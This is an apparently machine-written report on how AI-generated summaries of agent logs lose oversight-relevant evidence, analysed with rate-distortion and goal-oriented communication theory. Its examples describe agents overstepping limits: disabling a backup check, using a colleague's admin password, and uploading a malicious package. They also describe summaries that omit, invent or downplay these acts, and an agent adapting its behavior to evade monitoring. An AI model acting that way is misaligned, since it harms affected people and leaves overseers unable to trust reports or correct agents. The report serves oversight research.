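# Acceptable loss when AI models summarize evidence for human overseers

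## Where summaries stand between AI systems and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run programs, edit files, search the web and hand parts of a job to other agents. While it works, software keeps a record of every message, tool call and tool reply, and usually also of the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Overseeing the agent means finding out from this record what it did, and stepping in if it did something it should not have.

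A person can read the full record of a short chatbot conversation, but other models now do most of the reading when the record comes from an agent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models before release, describes a typical setup in which one advanced agent monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning text. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. A person then receives a summary, a warning flag or a list of search results. In this report, the summarizer is the model that condenses the record, and the reviewer is the person who makes decisions based on its output.

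Every summary leaves things out by design. The problem of acceptable loss is to work out what a reviewer can do without and still decide correctly, and how anyone could check. Having a person review the final output does not solve this problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that the mechanisms people would need to audit an agent's output are almost entirely missing. Even an attentive, expert reviewer can decide wrongly if the summary omits a detail that matters.

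### Why nobody reads the whole record

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analyzed a single run in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words). The lead agent made 554 tool calls, and 79 sub-agents did delegated work. Using the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token, reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks. That estimate is probably too low, since people read code and tool output more slowly than prose.

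Skipping the sub-agents' work would cut the review to about 70 hours, but that work produced 89 percent of the tokens, so the reviewer would miss most of what happened. Small tasks can also produce a lot to review. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

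Even a strong motive to read everything does not help much. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a 2026 hack involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the investigators used AI to read them, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and were left with doubts about whether its reports were truthful.

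The realistic alternative to a given summary is usually a different summary, or not looking at the evidence at all. Pilditch and colleagues, who build tools for model-assisted analysis, worry that it can end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

### One record from start to finish

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The agent works for 14 hours and makes 2,400 tool calls, and the log of its work comes to 3 million tokens.

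1. Software cuts the record into 60 pieces of about 50,000 tokens each, small enough for a model to take in at once.
2. The summarizer condenses each piece to about 300 tokens: what the agent was trying to do, what it did, anything that looked wrong.
3. A second model, which may be the same one with different instructions, condenses the 60 short summaries into one report of 500 tokens.
4. A classifier grades the report by how worrying it looks. The company ran 400 agent jobs that weekend, and the 12 with the worst grades go to the reviewer.
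5. The reviewer reads those 12 reports, opens the underlying passages for a few of them, and makes a decision on each run: clear it, investigate it, or stop the agent and undo its work.

Cutting 3 million tokens to 500 is a reduction of 6,000 to one, and it applies only to runs that reach the reviewer. Real systems work in roughly this way. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system at the AI developer Anthropic that condenses interactions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred each and then summarizes the summaries. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, from probes of the model's internal activity up to an automated investigation.

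### Where content disappears

Most of the content is lost in the individual summaries. A summarizer with 300 tokens for a 50,000-token piece has to drop nearly everything, and it can judge importance only from what is in that piece. If the agent deletes an old backup in hour ten, the deletion looks like housekeeping on its own. It is more concerning if the agent switched off the check on the new backup seven hours earlier, but a model that sees only hour ten cannot know that.

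The second model could connect the two events only if the first round's short summaries mentioned both, since it works from those summaries. This matters most for harms that exist only in the aggregate. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website, which could be ordinary testing or one click in a scheme to defraud advertisers. The second model can tell these apart only if the summaries include counts and repetitions that look pointless in any single case.

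A layer can also describe what agents were told to do instead of what they did. The tool built by Pilditch and colleagues labels each sub-agent by the instructions the lead agent gave it, and they caution that the sub-agent may have done something different. A report based only on these labels would describe the plan for most of the work.

Losses at successive stages compound. If each of two layers keeps 95 percent of the relevant events, and the classifier escalates 90 percent of the cases that contain them, the reviewer gets about 81 percent. This assumes the stages fail independently, which is probably false because models tend to treat the same events as minor. The overlap makes the total somewhat better than 81 percent, but it also concentrates the losses on the same kind of event.

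Some cases never reach a person. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act without approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore decided on 3 actions in 10,000. Trębacz and colleagues write that the system still catches many of the actions people would want stopped. That may well be right, but the snapshot doesn't show how many it misses. If even one in a thousand of the remaining 9,997 was an action people would want stopped, about ten such actions never reached a person. The share that people see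 can be smaller still. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in about five months and escalated about 1,000 conversations to people, fewer than one in ten thousand.

Summarizing a case and selecting which cases to report are different operations, but they are easy to confuse because one model often does both. If a summary leaves out part of a case, the reviewer still knows the case exists and can ask for more if the report seems thin. If the model wrongly leaves out the whole case, the reviewer sees nothing that would raise suspicion. Longer summaries help with the first problem, and a lower selection threshold or random checks help with the second, but both draw on the same limited review time. A reviewer with ten hours can spend six minutes on each of 100 cases or half an hour on each of 20.

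The operations also interact. In the invented example, the classifier grades the report, not the record. If in step 2 the summarizer leaves out one line describing an event, that event cannot raise the grade, and the case is missed in step 4.

Sometimes a case drops out because of a wrong setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes traffic that the company's safety classifiers did not check between May 2025 and April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so better summaries would not have helped anyone find the exchanges the classifiers would have caught. Finding them later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

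### Omission, false addition and change of emphasis

The statements in a summary can also mislead in more than one way. Here are three lines from the invented database job's log, with the matching text from the report.

| Line in the agent's log | Text in the report | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12 Backup check failed again. Turned the check off so the copy can continue. | "The copy continued through the night." | Omission |
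| 06:40 No time left to compare row counts. Skipping. | "The agent compared row counts and they matched." | False addition |
| 08:05 Table locked. Found an admin password in a colleague's settings file and used it. | "All 212 tables arrived on schedule, after a small permissions issue that the agent solved with an admin password from a settings file." | Change of emphasis |

An omission is something in the record that the summary leaves out. A false addition is a claim in the summary that the record does not support. A change of emphasis occurs when the summary states a fact correctly, but the fact's placement and wording make it look like a minor detail.

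They differ a good deal in how hard they are to catch. A reviewer can check for false additions by starting from the summary: take each claim, go to the passage it came from, and see whether the passage bears it out. Links make this cheap, and the tool that Pilditch and colleagues built ties every label to its source in the transcript for this reason. Omissions offer no such starting point, because there is no claim to click on. To find one, somebody has to go through the record, which is the work that the summary was supposed to save. (Ordinary code can help with events that people thought of in advance. The same tool pulls out things like operator messages and token counts without calling a model at all.)

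A summary that changes the emphasis can pass both checks. Every claim in the third row has support, and a completeness test would find the password mentioned, but a hurried reviewer might still clear the run.

### Why a good general summary can be bad for oversight

A report that gives each part of the job space in proportion to its share of the record works well for someone who wants to know how the weekend went. It would say that the database moved, the job took 14 hours, and a few things needed fixing. The reviewer needs the oversight-relevant content, which is anything in the record that would change the decision if the reviewer knew it. The importance of that content doesn't depend on how much of the record it fills. In the example, it is three log lines in a run of 2,400 tool calls, and the agent wrote all three as if they described minor nuisances.

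Passi and Singh observed a case of this kind in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group mean, so the final numbers fell within the test's tolerance, and the team found the problem only when it reviewed the agent's steps. A summary that gave only the two averages and the passing result would have satisfied someone curious about the flies, but it would have been useless to the team, which wanted to know whether the agent's method was acceptable.

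The lead researcher there also described an even smaller error. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label may be attached to the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

If one run in a thousand contains something serious, a summarizer that reported every run as routine would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Average accuracy is a reasonable way to compare summarizers for general use, but it barely measures how well they report the rare, serious runs that oversight is meant to catch.

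The agent's own commentary can also distort a summary. Anthropic has published an assessment of a 2026 hacking exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 was told it was offline, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the real internet. In a run of 1,881 actions, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning clearly identified the incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three places. Separate copies of the model, given the same tool outputs one at a time, judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. A summary that weighted each claim by how much of the text it took up would have reported a simulation. Strictly speaking, that would not be a false addition, because the agent's own words in the record support it. Anthropic found that a set of its monitors that rely on reasoning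 text would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### What "acceptable" has to specify

Whether a loss is acceptable depends on who bears it. The team that wanted the database moved may not care how the agent got into the locked table, as long as the data arrived. The colleague whose password it used will care, and so will customers if the unchecked backup turns out to be empty. None of these people reads the report, so the reviewer's satisfaction with it is weak evidence that the loss is acceptable.

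How much loss is acceptable also depends on the decision. A thin summary may be good enough for choosing which runs to investigate, since investigators go back to the record and can correct the summary's mistakes. Omissions do the most damage when a run is cleared, because usually nobody looks at it again. False additions are a bigger worry when the decision is to stop a run, because an invented offence can halt useful work.

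Loss here means the miss rate, the share of relevant items that the process fails to pass on. It has little to do with how much text is cut. A summary that drops 99.9 percent of a record can have a miss rate of zero, while one that drops a single line can have a miss rate of 100 percent if that line was the only relevant item. Deciding what loss is acceptable for a given reviewer making a given decision therefore involves two questions. What share of the events that would have changed the decision would the people who bear the consequences allow the process to lose? What evidence shows that the true share is no higher?

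A filter can miss half of the relevant runs and still have a very low elusion, which is the share of unread material that is relevant. Suppose 10 runs out of 10,000 are relevant, and a filter sends reviewers 100 runs that include 5 of those 10. The miss rate is 50 percent, but the elusion is 5 in 9,900, or about 0.05 percent. A developer who published only the elusion would make this filter look excellent. Nobody can calculate either number without opening some of the runs the filter set aside, because until then nobody knows how many relevant runs it missed.

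## What rate-distortion theory says about how short a summary can be

It is easier to establish how long a summary must be to miss nothing, because under certain assumptions anyone can calculate this in advance. The calculation uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates the length of a compressed message to the error in what a reader recovers from it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, published the central theorems of rate-distortion theory in 1959, and engineers have used them ever since for sound, images and video. Hardly anyone has applied them to the oversight of AI agents, so the figures for agent logs here come from putting invented numbers into published formulas.

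### Entropy and mutual information

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average number of bits it takes to say which value X took:

$$H(X) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose instead that the question is whether an agent's action was serious, and that one action in a thousand is. A "yes" carries about 10 bits of information but is rare, and a "no" carries almost none because it was expected, so the average is 0.0114 bits per answer. No method of recording a long series of such answers exactly can use fewer bits per answer on average, and good methods can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

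Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns Y. If X is the record and Y is the summary, the mutual information is the number of bits about the record that a perfect reader could get from the summary.

### The rate-distortion function

Reviewers don't need an exact copy of the record, so the theory adds a distortion measure: a rule d(x, y) that sets the cost of the reader ending up with y when the truth was x. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which the average cost can stay at or below a level D:

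$$R(D) = \min_{P_{Y|X}\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]\,\le\, D} I(X;Y)$$

R(D) is the smallest mutual information between X and Y that any method of turning x into y can have while keeping the average distortion at or below D. The method may involve chance.

Shannon's theorem, which Kostina and Verdú (2011) review in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, connects this formula to codes. It applies when a source emits independent symbols from a fixed distribution and a sequence's distortion is the average of its symbols' distortions. No code with a rate below R(D) can keep the average distortion at or below D, whatever the sequence's length. If the sequences are long enough, there are codes that do so at rates arbitrarily close to R(D). The proof shows that a randomly drawn list of possible messages works well on average, so it establishes that good codes exist but does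 not provide a practical one. At any fixed rate below R(D), the probability that the distortion exceeds D also approaches 1 as the sequences get longer.

### A log with 1,000 actions

In a log of 1,000 actions, each action is independently serious with probability p = 0.001, so the average log contains one serious action. The distortion D is the share of actions that the reader ends up with a wrong belief about. When D is below p, the minimum number of bits needed per action is R(D) = h(p) − h(D), where h is the binary entropy function. R(D) falls to zero once D reaches p.

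Sending the summary "nothing serious happened" for every log takes zero bits, because a message that never varies carries no information. The summary's average error is only 0.001, but it is false for 63 percent of logs and misses every serious action.

Marking every serious action exactly takes 1,000 × h(0.001), or about 11.4 bits per log. Roughly 1.9 of those bits convey how many serious actions the log contains, and the other 9.5 convey where they are.

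A useful option between these two is to forbid misses but allow false alarms. If the summary may flag a share q of all actions, the lowest possible rate is h(p) − q·h(p/q) per action. With q at 2 percent, that comes to about 5.7 bits per log. To illustrate, a summary could divide the log into 50 stretches of 20 actions each and name the stretch that contains the serious one. Picking one of 50 takes 5.6 bits, and the reviewer then reads 20 actions instead of 1,000.

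| Summary | Bits per log | Average error per action | Serious actions missed | Flagged actions to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing serious happened" | 0 | 0.001 | All | 0 |
| Flags 2 percent of actions, no misses allowed | 5.7 | 0.019 | None | About 20 |
| Marks the serious actions exactly | 11.4 | 0 | None | About 1 |

The summary that catches everything has 19 times the average error of the one that catches nothing. Average error is a bad distortion measure for oversight because it weights a missed act of sabotage the same as a false alarm. Weighting errors by their effect on the reviewer's decision would reverse the ranking.

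The numbers in the table are also small. A token from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry up to 14.9 bits, so in principle one token could encode the exact list for an average log. Identifying the three telling lines among the invented database job's 2,400 tool calls takes 31 bits, or about three tokens, and the report in that example had 500. Prose uses only a fraction of its theoretical capacity, and a reviewer needs to know what happened as well as where, but a sentence for each of the three events would still have fitted easily. If a 500-token report leaves out a disabled backup check, the summarizer probably had room for it, and either failed to identify the line as important or used the space for something else.

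### Average, worst case, or probability of a bad summary

R(D) limits the average error over many logs, so accurate reports on some logs can offset inaccurate reports on others. A process that reports 99 logs perfectly and gets ten actions wrong in the hundredth has the same average error as a process that gets one action wrong in every tenth log. A reviewer would want to know which process is in use.

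The strictest alternative is a worst-case limit, under which no log may exceed the allowed distortion. In the exact-marking example, this rules out compression for a fixed-length summary. Any pattern of serious and harmless actions could occur among the 1,000, so the summary needs all 1,000 bits.

Kostina and Verdú work mainly with a criterion between the two, the probability ε that the distortion exceeds the limit. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise treats this criterion as stricter than a limit on average distortion. If the summary of the 1,000-action log is allowed to fail to mark the serious actions exactly in 1 percent of logs, one of Kostina and Verdú's bounds gives a length of about 34.5 bits. That is enough for a separate message for every pattern with up to three serious actions, and for 58 percent of the 41 billion patterns with exactly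 four. Allowing no failures makes the summary 29 times as long.

They also give an approximation for any length n:

$$R(n, d, \varepsilon) \approx R(d) + \sqrt{\frac{V(d)}{n}}\;Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)$$

V(d), the rate-dispersion, measures how much the information content varies from symbol to symbol. The last factor is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε, which is 2.33 when ε is 1 percent. The formula gives 34.6 bits for the example. It leaves out smaller terms, so it can't generally be expected to come this close to the exact bound. About two thirds of the 34.6 bits allow for unusually eventful logs.

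A summary whose length can vary avoids most of this penalty. It can be nearly empty for a log with few problems and long for one with many, and it averages about 12 bits even when no errors are allowed. Allowing rare failures helps here too. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) reports a great advantage for variable-length codes that tolerate a nonzero chance of exceeding the distortion limit. This suggests that giving every report the same token limit is a poor design for oversight. A pipeline that allows 300 tokens for each piece of a log allows more than most pieces need and may allow too few for a piece with many problems.

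The probability criterion seems the best of the three for an organization that wants to state a tolerance for loss. People who bear the consequences can understand and dispute a limit like "no more than 1 percent of runs may lose any serious action," but not an average error of 0.001.

### When the record is only a trace of what matters

So far the summary only had to match the record. But the reviewer of the database job wants to know whether the new backup is usable, and the log doesn't show that. It contains some failed checks and a line in which the agent turned the check off. The backup may be empty, or the check may have been faulty.

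Information theorists call this a remote or noisy source. Dobrushin and Tsybakov posed the problem in 1962, and Witsenhausen extended the approach to a wider family of problems in 1980. In *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding*, Kostina and Verdú (2014) describe it with three quantities: the hidden fact S, the observation X, and the compressed version Z. In oversight, S is the state of the backup, X is the log, and Z is the summary. The summary can depend on the hidden fact only through the log, but the distortion d(S, Z) compares the summary with the fact itself.

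The problem looks harder than the ordinary one, yet it reduces to it through a substitute distortion measure:

$$\bar{d}(x,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d(S,z) \mid X = x\,\right]$$

For each record x and each possible summary z, one averages the true cost over everything the hidden fact might be, given that record. The lowest rate is then the ordinary rate-distortion function of the record with this measure in place of the original:

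$$R(D) = \min_{P_{Z|X}\,:\;\mathbb{E}[\bar{d}(X,Z)]\,\le\, D} I(X;Z)$$

Suppose that 30 percent of backups with a log like this turn out to be unusable, and that a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1. The substitute loss, which is the average over such backups, is then 0.3 for the verdict "usable" and 0.7 for "unusable". Neither verdict has zero loss, however long the summary is.

Suppose the hidden fact is a yes or no with even odds, and the record points the wrong way 10 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source* (2015) studies binary sources seen through noise and uses the same reduction. Applied to these numbers, it gives a reader error of 10 percent for a summary of one bit per case, 20 percent for 0.46 bits, and 50 percent for an empty summary. Even a reader with the entire record could not get the error down to 5 percent.

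When loss is measured as squared error, the total splits exactly into the error of the best estimate anyone could make from the full record and the error that compression adds to that estimate, a result that Kostina and Verdú credit to Wolf and Ziv. If the record justifies a 30 percent probability that the backup is unusable, the unavoidable part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A summary that rounds this probability to "about one in four" adds 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Only the 0.0025 comes from summarizing, and it is too small to justify a longer summary. Having the software test-restore a backup and log the result would reduce the total error far more. Kostina and Verdú stress that the exact split depends on squared error, but the distinction between the two sources of error is useful much more widely.

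The substitute measure has a limitation that matters for single cases. A cost of 0.3 can stand for a certain loss of 0.3 or for a 30 percent chance of losing everything. In an average over long sequences the two are equivalent. Under the probability criterion they aren't, and Kostina and Verdú prove that at finite lengths the remote problem is in general not equivalent to its substitute. Their correction adds a term to the rate-dispersion:

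$$\tilde{V}(d) = V(d) + \lambda^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\,d(S,Z) \mid X,Z\,\right]$$

λ is the steepness of the rate-distortion curve at d, and the variance captures how unpredictable the cost remains for someone who has both the record and the best possible summary. For small ε, a larger dispersion means a longer summary. An overseer who planned with the substitute alone would therefore set the length too low.

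### Keeping information about one chosen variable

All of this requires someone to specify a loss for each kind of error. The information bottleneck method, introduced by Tishby and colleagues, requires only a choice of which variable matters. Suppose the reader of a summary gives a probability for each possible value of S instead of a verdict, and receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability they gave the true value. A reader who gave the true value 90 percent receives a penalty of 0.15 bits, and one who gave it 1 percent receives 6.6. If the reader makes the best possible use of the summary, the average penalty is H(S | Z), the uncertainty about S that the summary leaves.

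Since H(S | Z) equals H(S) − I(S;Z), capping H(S | Z) means requiring the summary to retain a minimum amount of information about S. The problem is then to minimize I(X;Z), the information the summary carries about the record, while keeping I(S;Z) above a threshold. As Kostina and Verdú point out, the information bottleneck is the remote-source problem with this distortion measure.

The number of bits a summary must preserve then depends almost entirely on the choice of S. For the log of 1,000 actions, it is 0.95 bits if S is whether the log contains any serious action, and 11.4 bits if S is which actions were serious. If S is everything the agent did, it may be 20,000 bits, of which the information about which actions were serious makes up about 0.06 percent. A summary could keep 99.9 percent of the information about everything the agent did and still lose every serious action. Hearing that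 a summarizer keeps nearly all the information is therefore not reassuring unless we know what the information is about.

A related result, the data-processing inequality, limits what later stages of a pipeline can do. If the summary Z depends on S only through the record X, then

$$I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

and a second summary made from Z alone can hold no more information about S than Z does. (The impossibility half of Shannon's theorem follows from this inequality.) Even a far more capable second model could not restore what the first-round summaries of the database job left out. Putting the strongest model at the top of the pipeline and a cheap one at the bottom therefore protects against fewer losses than one might hope.

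The inequality stops applying once a later stage consults the record, because the stages no longer form a chain. This is a good reason to link summaries to their source passages and to let the second model request the original text of any piece that looks odd.

A reviewer is not always better off with the full record. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract with unlimited time. A person facing the 650 hours of reading in the run that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed will extract very little, and may well learn more from a good one-page summary. This is consistent with the inequality, which doesn't account for readers' limited time and energy.

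### A version of the theory for text

In the classical theory, a compressed message can be gibberish as long as the decoder turns it back into something good. People read summaries directly. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adjust the definitions to fit. They measure distortion between the text and the summary itself, and they define the rate R as the smallest number such that the summary never exceeds R times the length of the text. With T for the text, Z for the summary, ℓ(T) for the text's length and L̄ for the average length, their summarizer rate-distortion function is

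$$R_S(D) = \min_{P_{Z|T}\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(Z,T)]\,\le\, D} \frac{1}{\bar{L}}\, I\big(Z;T \mid \ell(T)\big)$$

They take logarithms to the base of the vocabulary size, so the result is in tokens of summary per token of text. They prove that any summarizer whose output is R times as long as its input, with an average distortion of at most D, must have R ≥ R_S(D). The bound is slightly looser if the output may also be shorter than R times the input's length.

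Their toy example has four equally likely texts (0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111) and four permitted summaries (0, 1, 00 and 111). A distortion table gives each text exactly one summary with zero distortion. A summarizer that always picks that summary needs up to three symbols for a four-symbol text, a rate of 0.75. At rate 0.5 the best average distortion is 0.25, and at rate 0.25 it is 0.75. The theoretical minimum rate for zero distortion is 0.5, because identifying one of four texts takes two bits and each text has four symbols. Summarizers that handle one text at a time don't reach that minimum in this example.

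To compute the curve when the texts and their probabilities are known, Arda and Yener adapt the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative method for problems of this type. It runs separately for each text length:

1. Start with any rule that gives, for each text, a probability for each summary.
2. Calculate how often each summary comes up overall under that rule.
3. Rewrite the rule so that the probability of each summary is proportional to its overall frequency times exp(β·d), where β is a negative number that sets how heavily distortion counts.
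4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rule settles, then calculate its rate and distortion.

Each value of β gives one point on the rate-distortion curve. The first requirement can't be met in practice for real text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible strings of just ten tokens, and CNN/DailyMail, the news collection the paper uses, has about 300,000 articles.

For real articles, they therefore use an approximation. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers meant to represent its meaning. They treat the embeddings as normally distributed and measure distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the text and its summary. The rate-distortion curve then has a closed form, called reverse water-filling. The method finds the directions in which the embeddings vary and sets a cutoff c. Each direction with variance λ above c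 adds ½·log(λ/c) to the rate, and the others add nothing.

Arda and Yener ran three widely used summarizers on the 11,490 articles in the collection's test set, with target lengths from half of the article down to a hundredth. All three stayed above the computed curve. The two tuned on this collection performed about equally well, and the third, tuned on different data, did worse. Arda and Yener say this ranking confirms that the distance between embeddings is a reliable measure of distortion. That conclusion seems too strong for a comparison of three models. The comparison shows that the measure can detect a general difference in quality, which is much easier than detecting one missing line.

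The curve also depends on how texts are embedded. Averaging the token embeddings to represent a text shrank the variance and lowered the curve, so the researchers used a different method. Near zero distortion the curve rises to infinity, even though copying the article achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1. The researchers call the curve a "plausible lower bound", which is about right, and they say its accuracy depends on how well the embedding captures meaning, how close the embeddings are to a normal distribution, and how reliable the estimated variances are.

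A more serious problem for oversight is that the ideal summarizer under squared distance would leave out the rare offences that the reviewer is looking for, unless they shift the embedding enormously. Reverse water-filling drops the directions with the least variance first. A feature that shifts the embedding by a fixed amount, and appears in half of all runs, has 250 times the variance of an equally large feature that appears in one run in a thousand. Other measures may do better. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures loss by counting the questions about a document that can no longer be answered from its summary.

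### Assumptions that oversight doesn't meet

The theory assumes that the summarizer knows exactly which actions are serious, and it leaves out the work of finding out. Real summarizers often get this wrong, as in the fruit fly case that Passi and Singh observed, where wrong data produced an acceptable result. The calculated 11.4 bits is therefore a minimum for conveying a judgment that someone has already made correctly, not an estimate of how long a given model's report must be to be safe.

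The theory also assumes that the statistics of the source are known. Suppose a team designs the 34.5-bit summary for logs in which one action in a thousand is serious, and then a model update raises the share to one in a hundred. The typical log now contains ten serious actions, but the summary has room for four at most, so the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 98 percent. The team could easily fix this by reserving one message for "more serious actions than fit here", but someone has to think of it. Otherwise, the guarantee can fail in exactly the runs that matter most. Serious actions in real logs also come in clusters, since an agent that has disabled a check is more likely to do damage later. And an agent that wanted to avoid attention could change its behavior in response to the monitoring, which would make past statistics a poor guide.

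The theory also assumes that many logs are compressed together. By Kostina and Verdú's formula, getting within 10 percent of the ideal 11.4 bits per log, with a 1 percent chance of any error in the batch, would require a batch of about 412 logs. A reviewer who has to decide tonight whether to stop an agent has only one. This is the least worrying of the failed assumptions, because a report of a few hundred tokens has far more capacity than it needs, even with inefficient coding.

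The fixed distortion measure is a bigger obstacle. Witsenhausen's reduction relies on the compressor's designer knowing the costs in advance. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) contrasts this with a setting in which the compressor has no such measure to optimize for. Oversight is often more like the second setting, because the question can change after the summary is written. On Monday, the reviewer of the database job wants to know whether the data arrived. By Wednesday, a colleague has noticed a strange login and wants to know who used the admin password. A summary that was optimal for Monday's question may contain no information about Wednesday's, and by the data-processing inequality, no further processing of that summary can add any, so the colleague would need the original log.

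## Judging loss by the reviewer's decision

Rate-distortion theory requires a distortion measure, and for oversight the natural one is the damage that a summary's errors do to the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer of the database job would have stopped the agent after reading the log but clears the run after reading the report, the loss is the harm caused by that mistake. If the reviewer would have cleared the run either way, the loss is zero. Goal-oriented communication is the study of messages judged by what the receiver achieves with them. Theoretical computer scientists and communications engineers have developed it more or less separately.

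### Feedback about the goal

In *Universal semantic communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2008) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. They studied a computer, Bob, that needs the answer to a hard problem, and a far more powerful computer, Alice, that could find it but doesn't share Bob's language. They showed that Alice can help if and only if Bob can verify the answer, possibly by asking Alice further questions.

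Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, extended this to goals of any kind. A meta-goal is what Bob really wants, and it may depend on facts he can't observe. A syntactic goal is one Bob can evaluate from the messages he receives, with the computing power he has. Informally, their main theorem is that Bob can achieve a goal with any helpful partner if and only if some verifiable goal suffices for it. In oversight, "no serious run slips through" is a meta-goal, because nobody observes the runs that slipped through. A company can observe that someone reviewed every flagged run, but it could meet that target every week and still miss half of the serious runs.

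*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) models three parties: a user, a server that may be able to help, and an environment that includes a referee. The referee determines whether the user has achieved the goal, but the user may never see the verdict, so it relies on sensing, a yes-or-no signal it can compute. Sensing is "safe" if failure always produces negative signals, possibly after a delay. It is "viable" if, with some server, the negative signals eventually stop. If sensing is safe and viable and the server is helpful, the user can succeed without knowing the server's language by trying one strategy after another and dropping each when the signal turns negative. This can be very slow, and Goldreich and colleagues prove that no general method is much faster for a natural class of servers.

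If we treat the reviewer as the user and the summarizer as the server, oversight has poor sensing, meaning that the reviewer often can't tell whether a decision was right. Escalating a flagged run leads to an investigation that shows whether the flag was right, but after clearing a run, the reviewer usually gets no feedback unless damage turns up later. A reviewer who learned only from this feedback would see every false alarm but few of the misses, and would tend to ask for fewer flags.

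In the theory, a user whose task repeats forever can fail a finite number of times and still count as successful. But in a one-shot task, the user has to know that the goal has been met before stopping, and Goldreich and colleagues show that sensing is then necessary. Clearing the database job and deleting the old database is a one-shot task. Another of their results supports a remedy they call exploration, in which the user gives the server problems that don't need solving to find out whether the current strategy works. An overseer can do the same by giving the summarizer a log whose contents the overseer already knows.

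### Compression for a task

Engineers began judging compression by its effect on decisions because bandwidth was limited. *A New Approach of Data Pre-processing for Data Compression in Smart Grids* (2020) considers controllers in a power network, such as one that schedules the charging of an electric car, which have access only to compressed consumption data. The compression is designed to minimize the controller's loss of utility. For example, a charger that has to pick the cheapest of 24 hours needs at most 4.6 bits a day to identify that hour, however detailed the price data are. *Goal-oriented compression for $L_p$-norm-type goal functions* (2024) describes an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts which inputs share a code to reduce this kind of loss. It also notes that rounding each number separately, a very common method, can significantly harm performance on the task.

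This work is closely related to the theory of remote sources. *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024) uses that theory to find the limits of task-based compression for long inputs, and the overview *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a generalization of rate-distortion theory that replaces symbol-by-symbol error with utility. The hard part is determining how useful a piece of data is. *Goal-oriented Resource Allocation for Collaborative Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) calls measuring progress toward the goal the main difficulty of the field. One proposal it discusses sends data in order of usefulness, but the server then needs an estimate of how useful new data is before it selects a device to send it. Summarizers have a similar problem, since the value of a log line is clear only to someone who has already worked out what it means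 for the decision.

Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) argue in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* that what a sender may discard depends on the tasks and the tolerated errors, not on who receives the message. On this view, a human reader doesn't necessarily need less than a machine. In one experiment, they rebuilt photographs from the inner layers of an image classifier. They could reproduce the classifier's original decisions at every layer they showed, but the chestnut wing patch that helps to separate two blue songbirds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, faded in pictures rebuilt from later layers. At one late layer, newly trained classifiers could tell the species apart 93.3 percent of the time from the layer's own data and 82.5 percent of the time from the rebuilt pictures.

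### Decision regret

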